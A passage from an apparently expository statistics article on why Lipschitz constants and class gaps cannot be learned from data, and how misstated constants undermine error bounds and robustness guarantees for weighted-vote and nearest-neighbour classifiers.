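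Other methods extrapolate from the observed slopes. One, by Wood and Zhang, appears in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), a paper on robots that learn by trial and error. It repeatedly draws a batch of pairs from the data and records the steepest slope in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to the recorded slopes and uses that limit as the estimate of L. This can correct an underestimate if some pairs came close to the steepest part of the function, but not if none did, because the recorded slopes then contain no information about that part.

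*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) estimates L by rounding the steepest observed slope up to the next value on a fixed list. If the list is 1, 2, 4, 8 and the true L is 5, the estimate is large enough once some observed slope exceeds 4. With exact measurements at random points, this happens after a finite number of measurements, but that number depends on the unknown function, so the user can't tell whether it has happened yet.

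The number of samples needed also grows quickly with the number of coordinates, d. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the probability that an estimate from n random samples has an error above η. In the worst case the bound is 3 · exp(−c · n · η^(2d−1)), where c depends on d. Halving η while keeping the same bound takes 8 times as many samples for two coordinates and about 524,000 times as many for ten. These samples are exact values of the function, which a classifier's training data never contain.

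### Labels make the problem harder

The slope between two labelled points is 0 if their labels agree and 1 divided by the distance between them if they don't. Suppose 1,000 points are spaced 0.002 apart along the gentle logistic curve, for which L is 1. About a quarter of neighbouring pairs have different labels, and each of these pairs has a slope of 500. Estimates of L from raw labels therefore grow without limit as the sample grows, unless the classes are separated.

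A standard correction for noisy measurements subtracts the most that noise could contribute. If each measurement is within e of the true value, the corrected slope between two of them is

(difference between the measurements − 2e) / distance,

or zero if that is negative. Huang and colleagues prove that the largest corrected slope approaches L as the samples fill the space, provided that e is the exact noise limit. They also note that none of the estimates along the way is an upper bound on L.

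For class labels, the corrected slope is always zero, whatever the true L. This is because an uncertain label can differ from the class probability by at least one half, so 2e is at least 1, while two labels never differ by more than 1.

Averaging the labels before taking slopes works better. *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu, 2011) divides the unit cube into m bins along each side and compares the function's average in neighbouring bins. If the function's second derivatives are bounded by M, the steepest slope between these averages lies between L − 7M/m and L, where L is the function's Lipschitz constant with distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate.

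With labels, each bin average also has a sampling error, which is magnified when we divide by the small distance between bins to get a slope. On a line with ten bins and 1,000 labels in each, the typical error in a slope is about 0.2 where the class probability is near one half. Narrower bins reduce the shortfall 7M/m but magnify the noise. Halving both the shortfall and the noise takes 2^(d+4) times as much data, which is 32 times for one coordinate and about 16,000 times for ten. Learning L this way is harder than learning the class probabilities, for which the factor is 2^(d+2).

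### How Murali and colleagues chose L

For their artificial data with overlapping classes, Murali and colleagues generated the labels from a logistic curve with a steepness of their choosing, so L = 0.15 is correct by construction. For the heartbeats and the MNIST digits they had to estimate L. They describe their method as a heuristic based on Strongin's, but it uses neither the steepest slope nor a safety factor. The formula is

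L ≥ P_t / (largest distance between two inputs),

where P_t is a threshold for how much a class probability may differ between two inputs.

The inequality is true if the class probability differs by P_t between two points in the data, because a change of P_t over at most the largest distance requires a slope of at least P_t divided by that distance. But this is a lower bound on L, and their theorem needs an upper bound. Their stated reason for the formula doesn't support it either. They assume that the closest inputs with matching labels differ by *at most* P_t in class probability, which concerns the smallest distances and gives no lower bound on L.

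For the logistic example with inputs from −1 to 1, the formula gives at most 1/2, since no probability can change by more than 1 and the largest distance is 2. This limit is the same for k = 4, where L is 1, and for k = 40, where L is 10. The result depends on how spread out the inputs are and hardly at all on how abruptly the classes change.

Murali and colleagues acknowledge that a guaranteed upper bound would need further assumptions, and they name the estimation of L as a main challenge for future work. Their data could still have served to test the values they chose. The estimate p̂_c(x) differs by at most the sampling error s from a weighted average of the true class probabilities at the training examples near x. Suppose the estimates at two inputs x and x′ are far apart. Then some example near x and some example near x′ must have true class probabilities that differ by at least p̂_c(x)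 − p̂_c(x′) − 2s. If D is the largest distance between an example in one neighbourhood and an example in the other,

L ≥ (p̂_c(x) − p̂_c(x′) − 2s) / D.

Suppose two heartbeats each have an effective sample count of 1,000, one surrounded only by normal beats and the other only by ventricular ones. With the correct σ, s is 0.08. If every reading lies between 0 and 1, D is at most 10, so L is at least 0.084. Dividing the failure probability among all five classes and 21,892 test beats raises s to 0.13 and reduces the lower bound on L to 0.073, which is still above the assumed value of 0.05. One such pair anywhere in the data would therefore refute the assumption, though the assumption could still be false if no pair refuted it.

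### Why an honest interval cannot learn the smoothness

It is impossible in general to assume a large L for safety and still get a shorter interval wherever the data look smooth. Mark Low proved this in 1997, and *An Adaptation Theory for Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* (Cai and Low, 2004) extended the result.

Their argument compares two functions that are hard to tell apart from the data. Suppose the class probability is one half everywhere on a line of length 1, and we have a million labels spread evenly along it. The second function is also one half, except for a narrow peak at x that rises to 0.5155 with slope 10. Only about 3,100 of the labels fall under the peak, and it changes their expected average by less than 0.01.

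An interval that is honest for L = 10 must cover 0.5155 at least 95% of the time if the peak is there. With so little evidence, any rule that wrongly dismisses the peak at most 5% of the time can dismiss it at most about 26% of the time when it is absent. So even when the class probability is flat, the interval includes 0.5155 at least 74% of the time. It also includes 0.5 at least 95% of the time, so it includes both values at least 69% of the time. Its average length is therefore at least 0.69 × 0.0155, or 0.0107. Someone who knew the function was flat could use all million labels at once and report an interval of length 0.002.

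The length thus depends on the L that the user assumes, even if the true function is much smoother. For one coordinate it is of order (L/n)^(1/3), so assuming an L ten times too large makes the interval about 2.2 times as long, and in general no other procedure can avoid the extra length. Cai, Low and Xia (2013) point out in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals for Regression Functions under Shape Constraints* that this holds even if the function has two derivatives and a slope strictly below the assumed limit. If the user could safely assume the extra smoothness, the length would shrink as n^(−2/5) instead of n^(−1/3).

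Unknown smoothness restricts estimates less than intervals. Bull (2011) explains in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* that some estimators reach the best possible rate of error even when the function's smoothness is unknown. But the data can't reliably show how large that error is, because a function may look smooth at every scale the sample can resolve and be rough at finer scales. A weighted vote with a well-chosen bandwidth may therefore classify heartbeats very accurately, even though nobody can prove this from the heartbeat data alone.

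Armstrong and Kolesár (2018), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, conclude that, in practice, the user has to state the smoothness bound openly. Methods that seem to avoid a bound rely on one implicitly. For example, statisticians often pick a bandwidth small enough that the bias should be negligible, a practice called undersmoothing. At any sample size, the resulting interval keeps its coverage only for functions up to some level of roughness, which Armstrong and Kolesár show how to calculate. They recommend setting the bound from knowledge of the problem. They also offer a rule of thumb for estimating it, but say that the coverage of the resulting intervals depends on extra assumptions.

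The choice of bound can change a study's conclusion. Armstrong and Kolesár reanalysed a 2007 study that had found lower child mortality in American counties that got help applying for Head Start, a programme for poor children. The study's confidence intervals ignored possible bias. When Armstrong and Kolesár allowed for bias by bounding the curve's second derivative, the uncertainty was much larger than the study had reported, unless the bound was so small that the curve had to be nearly straight.

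### With no assumption at all, intervals stay wide

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that without a smoothness assumption, intervals for the class probability that are valid for every distribution can't shrink to zero width, however large the sample. The result covers two classes and a fairly weak requirement, that the interval contains the class probability with probability at least 1 − α on average over new inputs. The only condition on the inputs is that no single input has positive probability, so exact repeats don't occur.

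If no input appears twice, samples drawn when the class probability is one half everywhere look the same as samples drawn when every input has a fixed label and the labels are as irregular as coin tosses. With fixed labels, the class probability at each input is 0 or 1, and a valid interval has to contain it at least 95% of the time if α = 0.05. Because the samples look the same, the procedure has to give intervals that are just as wide when the class probability is one half as when the labels are fixed.

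Barber calculates the smallest possible average length exactly. If the class probability is one half everywhere, this minimum is 1 − α, or 0.95 for a 95% interval. A procedure can achieve it without using the data, by reporting the whole range from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases and an empty set in the rest. The table gives the minimum for other constant class probabilities.

| Class probability at every input | Smallest average length of a 95% interval |
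|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 |

The intervals can be short only where the label is nearly certain. If the class probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9 at every input, their average length is at least 0.75.

Assuming that some Lipschitz constant exists, with no limit on its size, doesn't help. With 1,000 training examples, we could divide the input space into a million equally likely cells, give each cell a fixed label by a coin toss, and join neighbouring cells with very short, steep ramps in the class probability. Its Lipschitz constant is then finite but enormous. A new input shares its cell with a training example only about 0.1% of the time, so the sample still looks like coin tosses and Barber's reasoning applies almost unchanged. The guarantee of Murali and colleagues therefore depends entirely on the value they use for L.

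### Learning the average error instead

The impossibility results concern intervals for the class probability. A user who only needs to know how often a classifier is wrong can test it on held-out examples, without knowing L or γ. The bounds of Gottlieb and colleagues use the sample gap to guarantee an error rate from the training data, and choosing L after seeing the data loosens them only slightly.

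A simpler argument works for nearest neighbours. The sample gap is the smallest distance between two training examples with different labels. Removing an example from a set of n + 1 independent labelled examples increases the gap for at most two choices of example. Each example is equally likely to be the last one drawn, so the last one reduces the gap with probability at most 2/(n + 1). If a new input is closer than the sample gap to a training example with the wrong label for it, adding that input would reduce the gap. The probability that a new input's nearest neighbour is within the sample gap and has the wrong label is therefore at most 2/(n + 1), which is 0.02% for 9,999 training examples.

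This result needs no gap between the true classes, but it concerns an average over training samples and new inputs, so it doesn't cover an input that an attacker chose or give assurance about any particular heartbeat. If two identical inputs in the sample have different labels, as in the house-number images, the sample gap is zero and the result guarantees nothing.

Robustness can also be guaranteed without knowing the constants. If the nearest training example is at distance a from an input and the nearest example of any other class is at distance b, the nearest-neighbour prediction can't change within (b − a)/2 of the input. Both distances are measured to training examples, so this radius doesn't depend on γ. Held-out examples can then be used to estimate how often the prediction is also correct. As with a trained model's certified radius, the user loses the proof that the prediction is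 correct at a given new input.

*Near-optimal Delta-convex Estimation of Lipschitz Functions* (Balázs, 2025) gives an algorithm for numerical predictions that doesn't require a known L, because it uses a penalty in the fitting procedure instead. Its average squared error shrinks at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. The rate depends on the dimension of the region the data occupy, which may be much smaller than the number of coordinates. The result doesn't include an interval for the prediction at any given input.

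Bubeck and colleagues use their binned slopes for a problem of this averaging kind. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an input and receives a random reward whose average depends on the input. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always picking the best input. Their learner first samples the whole space evenly to get a rough estimate of L, then uses the estimate to choose a bin size. Over T rounds, its worst-case regret is of the order

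L^(d/(d+2)) · T^((d+1)/(d+2)),

in its dependence on L and T, which no learner can improve even if it knows L. The proof assumes that second derivatives are bounded, but the learner doesn't need to know the bound.

A rough estimate is enough here because a mistake reduces reward but doesn't falsify a stated guarantee about an input. The lost reward can still be large. *Transfer Learning in Bandits with Latent Continuity* (2021) estimates L from earlier rounds of similar problems and adds a margin, because too small a value can make regret grow almost in proportion to time. The learner of Bubeck and colleagues gives no bound on the average reward at a particular input, and its user can't calculate the regret bound in advance because it still depends on L.

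### Assuming a shape instead of a constant

Intervals for individual inputs don't need L if another assumption rules out the hidden peak. One such assumption is that the class probability never falls as a measurement rises. The average class probability just to the right of x is then at least p(x), and the average just to the left is at most p(x). In the logistic example with k = 4 and 1,000 evenly spread dots, about 60% of the 100 dots just to the right of the boundary are red. Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.14 for sampling error, so the class probability at the boundary is at most about 0.74. The dots on the left give a lower limit of about 0.26, and the two limits together form a 95% interval.

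For such functions, Cai and colleagues construct intervals whose length adapts to the function. The length shrinks as n^(−1/3) where a rising function has a clear slope and as n^(−1/2) where it is flat. For each rising function, the expected length is within a constant factor of the shortest possible for any interval valid for all rising functions. They obtain a similar result for convex functions, which curve upwards throughout.

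These intervals lose their guarantee if the assumed shape is wrong. The probability of a class may rise with a single measurement, as the chance of a disease may rise with the level of a marker in the blood. But with 100 readings of a heartbeat, it is hard to say whether higher or lower values should make "normal" more likely, and for many measurements the normal range is in the middle.

Bull instead assumes self-similarity, which means the function is about as rough at fine scales as at coarse ones. The data show how rough the function is at coarse scales, which limits how rough it can be at scales too fine to observe. Under this assumption, Bull constructs honest confidence bands for functions of one variable. The bands adapt to the function's smoothness and don't require a prior limit on its constant.

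He also shows that the excluded functions are exceptional, in the sense that a function drawn at random in a natural way is self-similar with probability one. But the user must still set two parameters that determine how strict the condition is, and the bands lose their guarantee for the excluded functions. The functions that cause trouble include a class probability that varies gently almost everywhere but has one abrupt step too narrow for the sample to show, which plausibly describes two nearly separated classes.

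### Conformal prediction covers labels, on average

Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, replaces the interval for a class probability with a set of possible labels. A common version works as follows:

1. Train any classifier on part of the data.
2. For each of 999 held-out examples, calculate a score of 1 minus the estimated probability of its true label. A high score means that the label surprised the classifier.
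3. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as a threshold.
4. For a new input, report every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The set contains the true label with probability at least 95% if the new example comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 950 with probability at least 95%. This guarantee doesn't depend on a Lipschitz constant, a gap between classes or the classifier's accuracy, though a poor classifier produces larger sets.

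Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee coverage at each input. If 1% of heartbeats are fusion beats, its prediction sets could miss the true label for all of them, contain it for 96% of the others, and still reach 95% coverage overall. Barber cites proofs from 2012 and 2014 that, for numerical predictions, no method that gives intervals of finite length can guarantee coverage at every input for all distributions. Conformal prediction's overall guarantee also doesn't extend to inputs that an attacker picks.

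The sets also can't replace an estimate of the class probability. Where both labels are about equally likely, a set usually has to contain both to reach 95% coverage, and Barber notes that this is true even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. A clinician would learn that the label is uncertain, but not whether the chance of an irregular beat is 30% or 60%.

Calibration also concerns groups of inputs, so it is a weaker requirement than giving the correct probability for each input. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the inputs to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 belong to the class. In the logistic example, a classifier that assigns a probability of one half to every dot is perfectly calibrated, although the true class probability ranges from 0.02 to 0.98.

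## What happens to the guarantees when the constants are wrong?

L and γ have to come from outside the data, so a user can assume a wrong value and get no warning. The damage depends on which constant is wrong and whether the assumed value is too high or too low.

### An understated Lipschitz constant

Murali and colleagues use L = 0.15 and λ = 0.2 for their artificial data. With an effective sample count of 100, the sampling term is 0.23 and the error bound is 0.26. If the two highest estimates differ by g = 0.8, the most probable class stays the same within a radius of about 0.93.

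Now suppose the true L is 0.45. The bias can be as large as 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09, so the error bound should be 0.32. The radius should be only 0.18.

| True L | Correct error bound | Correct radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 0.85 | 0.40 | none |

The error bound changes little because L only enters it through Lλ, the most the class probability can change over the short distance λ. The radius depends on L over a much longer distance. Substituting the error bound into the radius formula and simplifying gives

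radius = (g − 2 · sampling term) / (2L) − λ.

Tripling L divides the first term by three, from 1.13 to 0.38. Subtracting λ = 0.2 then removes more than half of that. If the user relies on the false radius of 0.93, an input at that distance could belong to the supposedly most probable class with a probability of only 0.16.

The heartbeat experiment is just as sensitive. With the assumed L of 0.05 and a bandwidth of 0.75, the same g and effective sample count give a radius of 2.65. If L were 0.1, the radius would be 0.95, and if L were above 0.23, there would be none.

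### More data can make a false interval worse

At a fixed bandwidth, more training examples shrink the sampling term but don't change the bias. If the interval doesn't allow for the full bias, adding examples narrows it around the wrong value.

For example, suppose the class probability follows a logistic curve with k = 1.8, so that L = 0.45, and we estimate it at the boundary, where it is 0.5. If all the neighbours lie 0.2 to the right, their class probability is 0.589 and the bias is 0.089. A user who assumes L = 0.15 allows for a bias of only 0.03. The table shows how often the resulting "95%" interval contains the true value if all neighbours have equal weight.

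| Neighbours | Half-width of the interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 91% |
| 3,000 | 0.08 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | practically 0% |

With 100 neighbours, the sampling term is large enough to compensate for the wrong constant, but with 10,000 the interval is narrow and almost always misses the true value. If the neighbours were spread evenly on both sides of the boundary, their errors would cancel and the interval would still cover the true value. Coverage is therefore worst where neighbours lie mostly on one side, such as at the edge of the data.

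Freeman (2026), in *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals*, found the same pattern in simulations of studies that compare trends before and after a policy change, where intervals that ignored a fixed bias lost coverage as the sample grew. In another simulation, the bandwidth shrank as the sample grew, so the bias and the sampling error fell together. An interval that ignored the bias covered the true value about 91% of the time instead of 95%. Shrinking the bandwidth therefore limits the harm from an understated L, although it doesn't make the interval honest.

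### An overstated gap

Overstating the gap does not harm a weighted vote as long as the bandwidth is smaller than the true gap. Murali and colleagues use a gap γ of 6.67 and a bandwidth λ of 0.2, so the true gap could be 30 times smaller than assumed without causing any errors.

When the gap is smaller than the bandwidth, a point near the gap can have neighbours from both classes. Suppose red dots occur only at 0.05 and above and blue dots only at −0.05 and below, so the true gap is 0.1. Suppose also that blue dots are nine times as dense, much as normal heartbeats outnumber irregular ones. With a bandwidth of 0.2, a red dot at 0.05 has red neighbours over a length of 0.2 and blue neighbours over a length of 0.1. If all neighbours are weighted equally, the estimated probability of red is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 0.18, although the true probability is 1.

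With 1,000 neighbours and the assumed γ of 6.67, the interval is narrow, from 0.07 to 0.29, but it misses the true value by 0.71. With the correct γ of 0.1, the bias bound λ/γ would be 2, which would at least show that the estimate can't be trusted.

This failure is much more abrupt than the one from an understated L. In the same example, the vote at the edge of the red region is unanimous for red when the gap is just above 0.2 and favours blue once the gap is below 0.18. With an understated L, the error exceeds the stated bound by at most λ times the shortfall in L, or 0.06 when the true L is 0.45 instead of 0.15.

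Some guarantees from a gap weaken gradually as the error in the gap grows. If the nearest example of the same class is at distance s, the nearest-neighbour rule is robust within (γ − s)/2, so overstating γ by 0.1 overstates this radius by 0.05. Although more data hurts a vote with a fixed bandwidth, it helps this rule, because the nearest example eventually comes closer than even a small true gap and then has the right label.

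### The cost of cautious constants

If a user who is unsure of L picks a very large value, the error bound can become too loose to establish which of two classes is more probable. With L = 1.5, ten times the value for the artificial data, the bias term at λ = 0.2 is 0.3 and the total error bound is 0.53. Even if all 100 neighbours belong to one class, the lower limit on that class's probability is 0.47, which is below the required 0.5.

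The user can bring the bias term back to 0.03 by making the bandwidth ten times smaller, but keeping 100 neighbours within that bandwidth then takes about 10 times as much data with one coordinate, 100 times with two and ten billion times with ten. Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich (2020), in *Functions with average smoothness*, give the general rule that the number of examples needed for a fixed precision grows roughly as L^d, where d is the number of coordinates.

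A cautiously low estimate of the gap γ similarly requires more training data. Halving the estimate multiplies the number of cells that need a training example by about 2^d.

Freeman also measures the precision lost to caution by asking which false values an honest interval can't reliably rule out. Suppose the true class probability is 0.6, the bias is at most 0.09 and there is no sampling error. If the bias is −0.09, the estimate is 0.51 and the interval runs from 0.42 to 0.60. If the bias is +0.09, the estimate is 0.69 and the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.78. The user doesn't know the direction of the bias, so any value from 0.42 to 0.78 might fall inside the interval.

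Freeman calls this range the dead zone. It extends on either side of the true value by twice the bias bound, or 2Lλ for the weighted vote if the bias can be as large as Lλ. No honest interval built from an estimate with a fixed kernel and bandwidth is guaranteed to exclude a value in the dead zone more often than its permitted error rate, such as 5%.

The dead zone limits what a user can establish, no matter how many examples they have. With L = 0.15 and λ = 0.2, they can reliably show from the data that a class has a probability above one half only if its true probability is above 0.56. With L = 0.45, the true probability has to be above 0.68.

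Just outside the dead zone, the user needs far more data. Freeman compares the sample size needed for an honest interval with the size needed by someone who knows that the bias is zero. If the true value is Δ away from the one to be ruled out, and B is the bias bound, the ratio for a fixed bandwidth is approximately

(Δ / (Δ − 2B))².

If the user wants to show that a class probability of 0.7 is above one half, Δ is 0.2. With L = 0.15, B is 0.03 and the user needs about twice as many examples as if B were 0. With L = 0.45, B is 0.09 and the user needs 100 times as many, and with L = 0.5 no number of examples is enough.

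If the bandwidth shrinks as the sample grows, so that the bias bound and the sampling error fall at the same rate, the loss of precision stays modest. Freeman's example is a study of the incumbent party's advantage in US House elections. The estimate is 5.85 percentage points, and allowing for bias widens its interval by only 18%. The estimate is well outside the dead zone, which extends 1.78 points around zero.

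Freeman recommends reporting the half-width of the dead zone next to every such interval. For a heartbeat classifier with L = 0.05 and λ = 0.75, the half-width would be 0.075. Readers could then see which differences in probability the classifier can't reliably detect, even with unlimited data.

### Assumptions that hold for most inputs

A single unusual pair of inputs can force a user to assume a very large L or a tiny γ, even if the rest of the data are well behaved. One solution is to let the assumption fail for a small share of inputs.

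In 2013 Ruth Urner and Shai Ben-David studied a condition of this kind, called probabilistic Lipschitzness. For each L, it limits the share of inputs that have some other possible input whose class probability differs from theirs by more than L times the distance between the two. In the logistic example with k = 40 and inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, L must be 10 to cover every input, but L = 5 covers all but about one in eight.

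The bias is still at most Lλ at every input that satisfies the condition. If 1% of inputs violate it, a 95% interval for a randomly drawn input is right at least 94% of the time. But the guarantee no longer applies to every input, and the user doesn't know which inputs are the exceptions.

When labels are certain, the condition limits the share of inputs that have an input of another class nearby. Suppose that on the unit square 1% of inputs lie within 0.1 of another class. With 8,300 examples, the nearest-neighbour rule's expected error is at most 2%, of which 1% comes from cells with no training examples and 1% from the inputs near another class. If the gap instead had to hold for every pair of inputs from different classes, and the closest pair was 0.001 apart, the same kind of argument would need about 74 million examples for a bound of 1%.

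*PLAL* (Urner, Wulff and Ben-David, 2013) uses the same condition to prove that a procedure for choosing which examples people should label reduces the number of labels that several common learning methods need.

Average smoothness replaces the steepest slope overall with the average local slope. Ashlagi and colleagues define the local slope at x as the steepest slope between x and any other input, and average it over all inputs. In the logistic example with k = 40, this average is about 2.6, while L is 10.

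If two classes meet at a sharp boundary, L and the ordinary average of the local slopes are both infinite. Ashlagi and colleagues therefore also use a weaker average. They multiply each slope by the share of inputs whose local slope is at least that large, then take the largest product. For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1 and the label jumps by 1 at the midpoint. The local slope at distance t from the boundary is 1/t, so 1/10 of inputs have a local slope of at least 10, and 1/100 have a local slope of at least 100. The product is 1 in both cases, and the weaker average is also 1.

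Unlike probabilistic Lipschitzness, this approach doesn't require the user to assume anything about the true class probabilities. The learner fits a function with a limited average slope to the sample, and the theory bounds how much the function's average error on new inputs can exceed its error on the sample. The bound shrinks slowly, as n^(−1/(8d)). Even with one coordinate, a million examples reduce it by a factor of only 5.6. Hanneke, Kontorovich and Kornowski, in *Near-optimal learning with average Hölder smoothness*, later extended the idea to a broader kind of smoothness and proved both upper and lower bounds on the error.

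A learner can also discard the training examples that violate the assumption, as Gottlieb and colleagues do, which adds k/n to the error bound when k of the n examples are discarded. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) takes a similar approach for an attacker who can move a network's internal representation of an input any distance, but only in randomly drawn directions. Its main error bound assumes separated classes, but removing outliers gives almost the same bound when some examples violate that assumption. If the attacker can make some directions more likely than others, the bound rises in proportion to how much more likely they are.

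### A small exceptional region can be within an attacker's reach

Average error weights a region by how often inputs fall in it. An attacker can move nearby inputs into the region, so its shape and position matter as well as its probability.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, and a classifier is right everywhere except in strips 0.001 wide that repeat every 0.1. The strips cover 1% of the square, so ordinary accuracy is 99%. But every input is within 0.05 of a strip, so an attacker who can move inputs by up to 0.05 can make the classifier fail on all of them, and astuteness is zero.

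If the same 1% formed a single disc well inside the square, its radius would be 0.056. Alterations of up to 0.05 could reach the disc only from points within 0.106 of its center, which cover 3.6% of the square. In general, a user who relies on an assumption that holds for most inputs has to count every input within the perturbation radius of an exception. That count depends on how the exceptions are arranged as well as on their share.

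Random tests may not reveal the danger either. If an input with 3,072 coordinates lies 0.1 from a flat decision boundary, an attacker can push it across by moving it slightly more than 0.1 in the right direction. But a random point from the ball of radius 0.2 around the input has a probability below 10^(−190) of lying across the boundary, because nearly all directions in so many dimensions run almost parallel to it.

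Sutton, Zhou and colleagues observed this in trained image classifiers in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023). Small, well-chosen changes fooled accurate networks on many images, while much larger random changes rarely did. A network can therefore pass tests on both new and noisy images and still be easy to attack.

### When conditions change after training

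Suppose a clinic starts to see older patients, whose heartbeats are rare in the training data. The error bound at a given heartbeat doesn't depend on how often that heartbeat occurs, so it remains valid as long as each heartbeat's class probabilities stay the same and L is large enough for the new heartbeats too. However, the bound is wide where training examples are sparse.

Guarantees about average error don't hold after this change. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of common heartbeats and 20% of rare ones, and 5% of heartbeats are rare, its average error is about 2%. If half of the new patients' heartbeats are of the rare kind, its average error rises to 10.5%, even though its error rate on each kind is the same. The share of inputs that violate probabilistic Lipschitzness can grow in the same way.

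A change in the class probabilities invalidates the error bound. This can happen even if normal and irregular beats look the same as before and only their frequencies change. Suppose 10% of beats were irregular in the training data and 30% are at the new clinic. The odds that a beat is irregular, before anyone looks at its trace, rise from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 3.9. For an ambiguous trace, the odds rise by the same factor, so a probability of 0.20 becomes 0.49, which is outside the interval of 0.20 ± 0.11 from the old data. If the classes are separated, the change in frequency has no effect, because each trace can still come from only one class.

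If the class probability at every input has changed by at most a known amount, the user can add that amount to the error bound. For the artificial data, a possible change of 0.05 raises the bound from 0.26 to 0.31 and lowers the robustness radius from 0.93 to 0.60.

We can sometimes calculate this amount from the Lipschitz constant. Suppose a new heart monitor records each of a trace's 100 readings 0.05 too high. Each trace then moves a Euclidean distance of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, so the class probability at any given trace changes by at most 0.5L. This limit is 0.025 with the assumed L of 0.05, but it would be 0.25 if the true L were 0.5. Understating L therefore also makes a change of equipment look safer than it is.

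An input that is at least γ away from every training example could belong to any known class or to a new one. A method that takes a vote only among training examples within a limited bandwidth finds none near such an input and returns no estimate, which warns the user. The nearest-neighbour rule still returns a label, so the user gets no such warning.

New inputs can also fall inside the old gap. Suppose all the blue training dots were to the left of −0.5 and all the red ones to the right of 0.5, and a new kind of red dot then appears at −0.1. The nearest training dot is blue and about 0.4 away, which is less than the old gap of 1, so the check based on that gap wrongly labels the new dot as certainly blue.

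A clinic can detect some of these changes without new labels. If more heartbeats than before have a small effective sample count, the mix of inputs has changed. Detecting a change in the class probabilities takes new labels, though sometimes not many. If the old interval for a group of similar traces is 0.20 ± 0.11 and the true probability is now 0.49, then with 100 newly labelled beats, a one-sided 95% limit from Hoeffding's inequality would reveal the change about 88% of the time.
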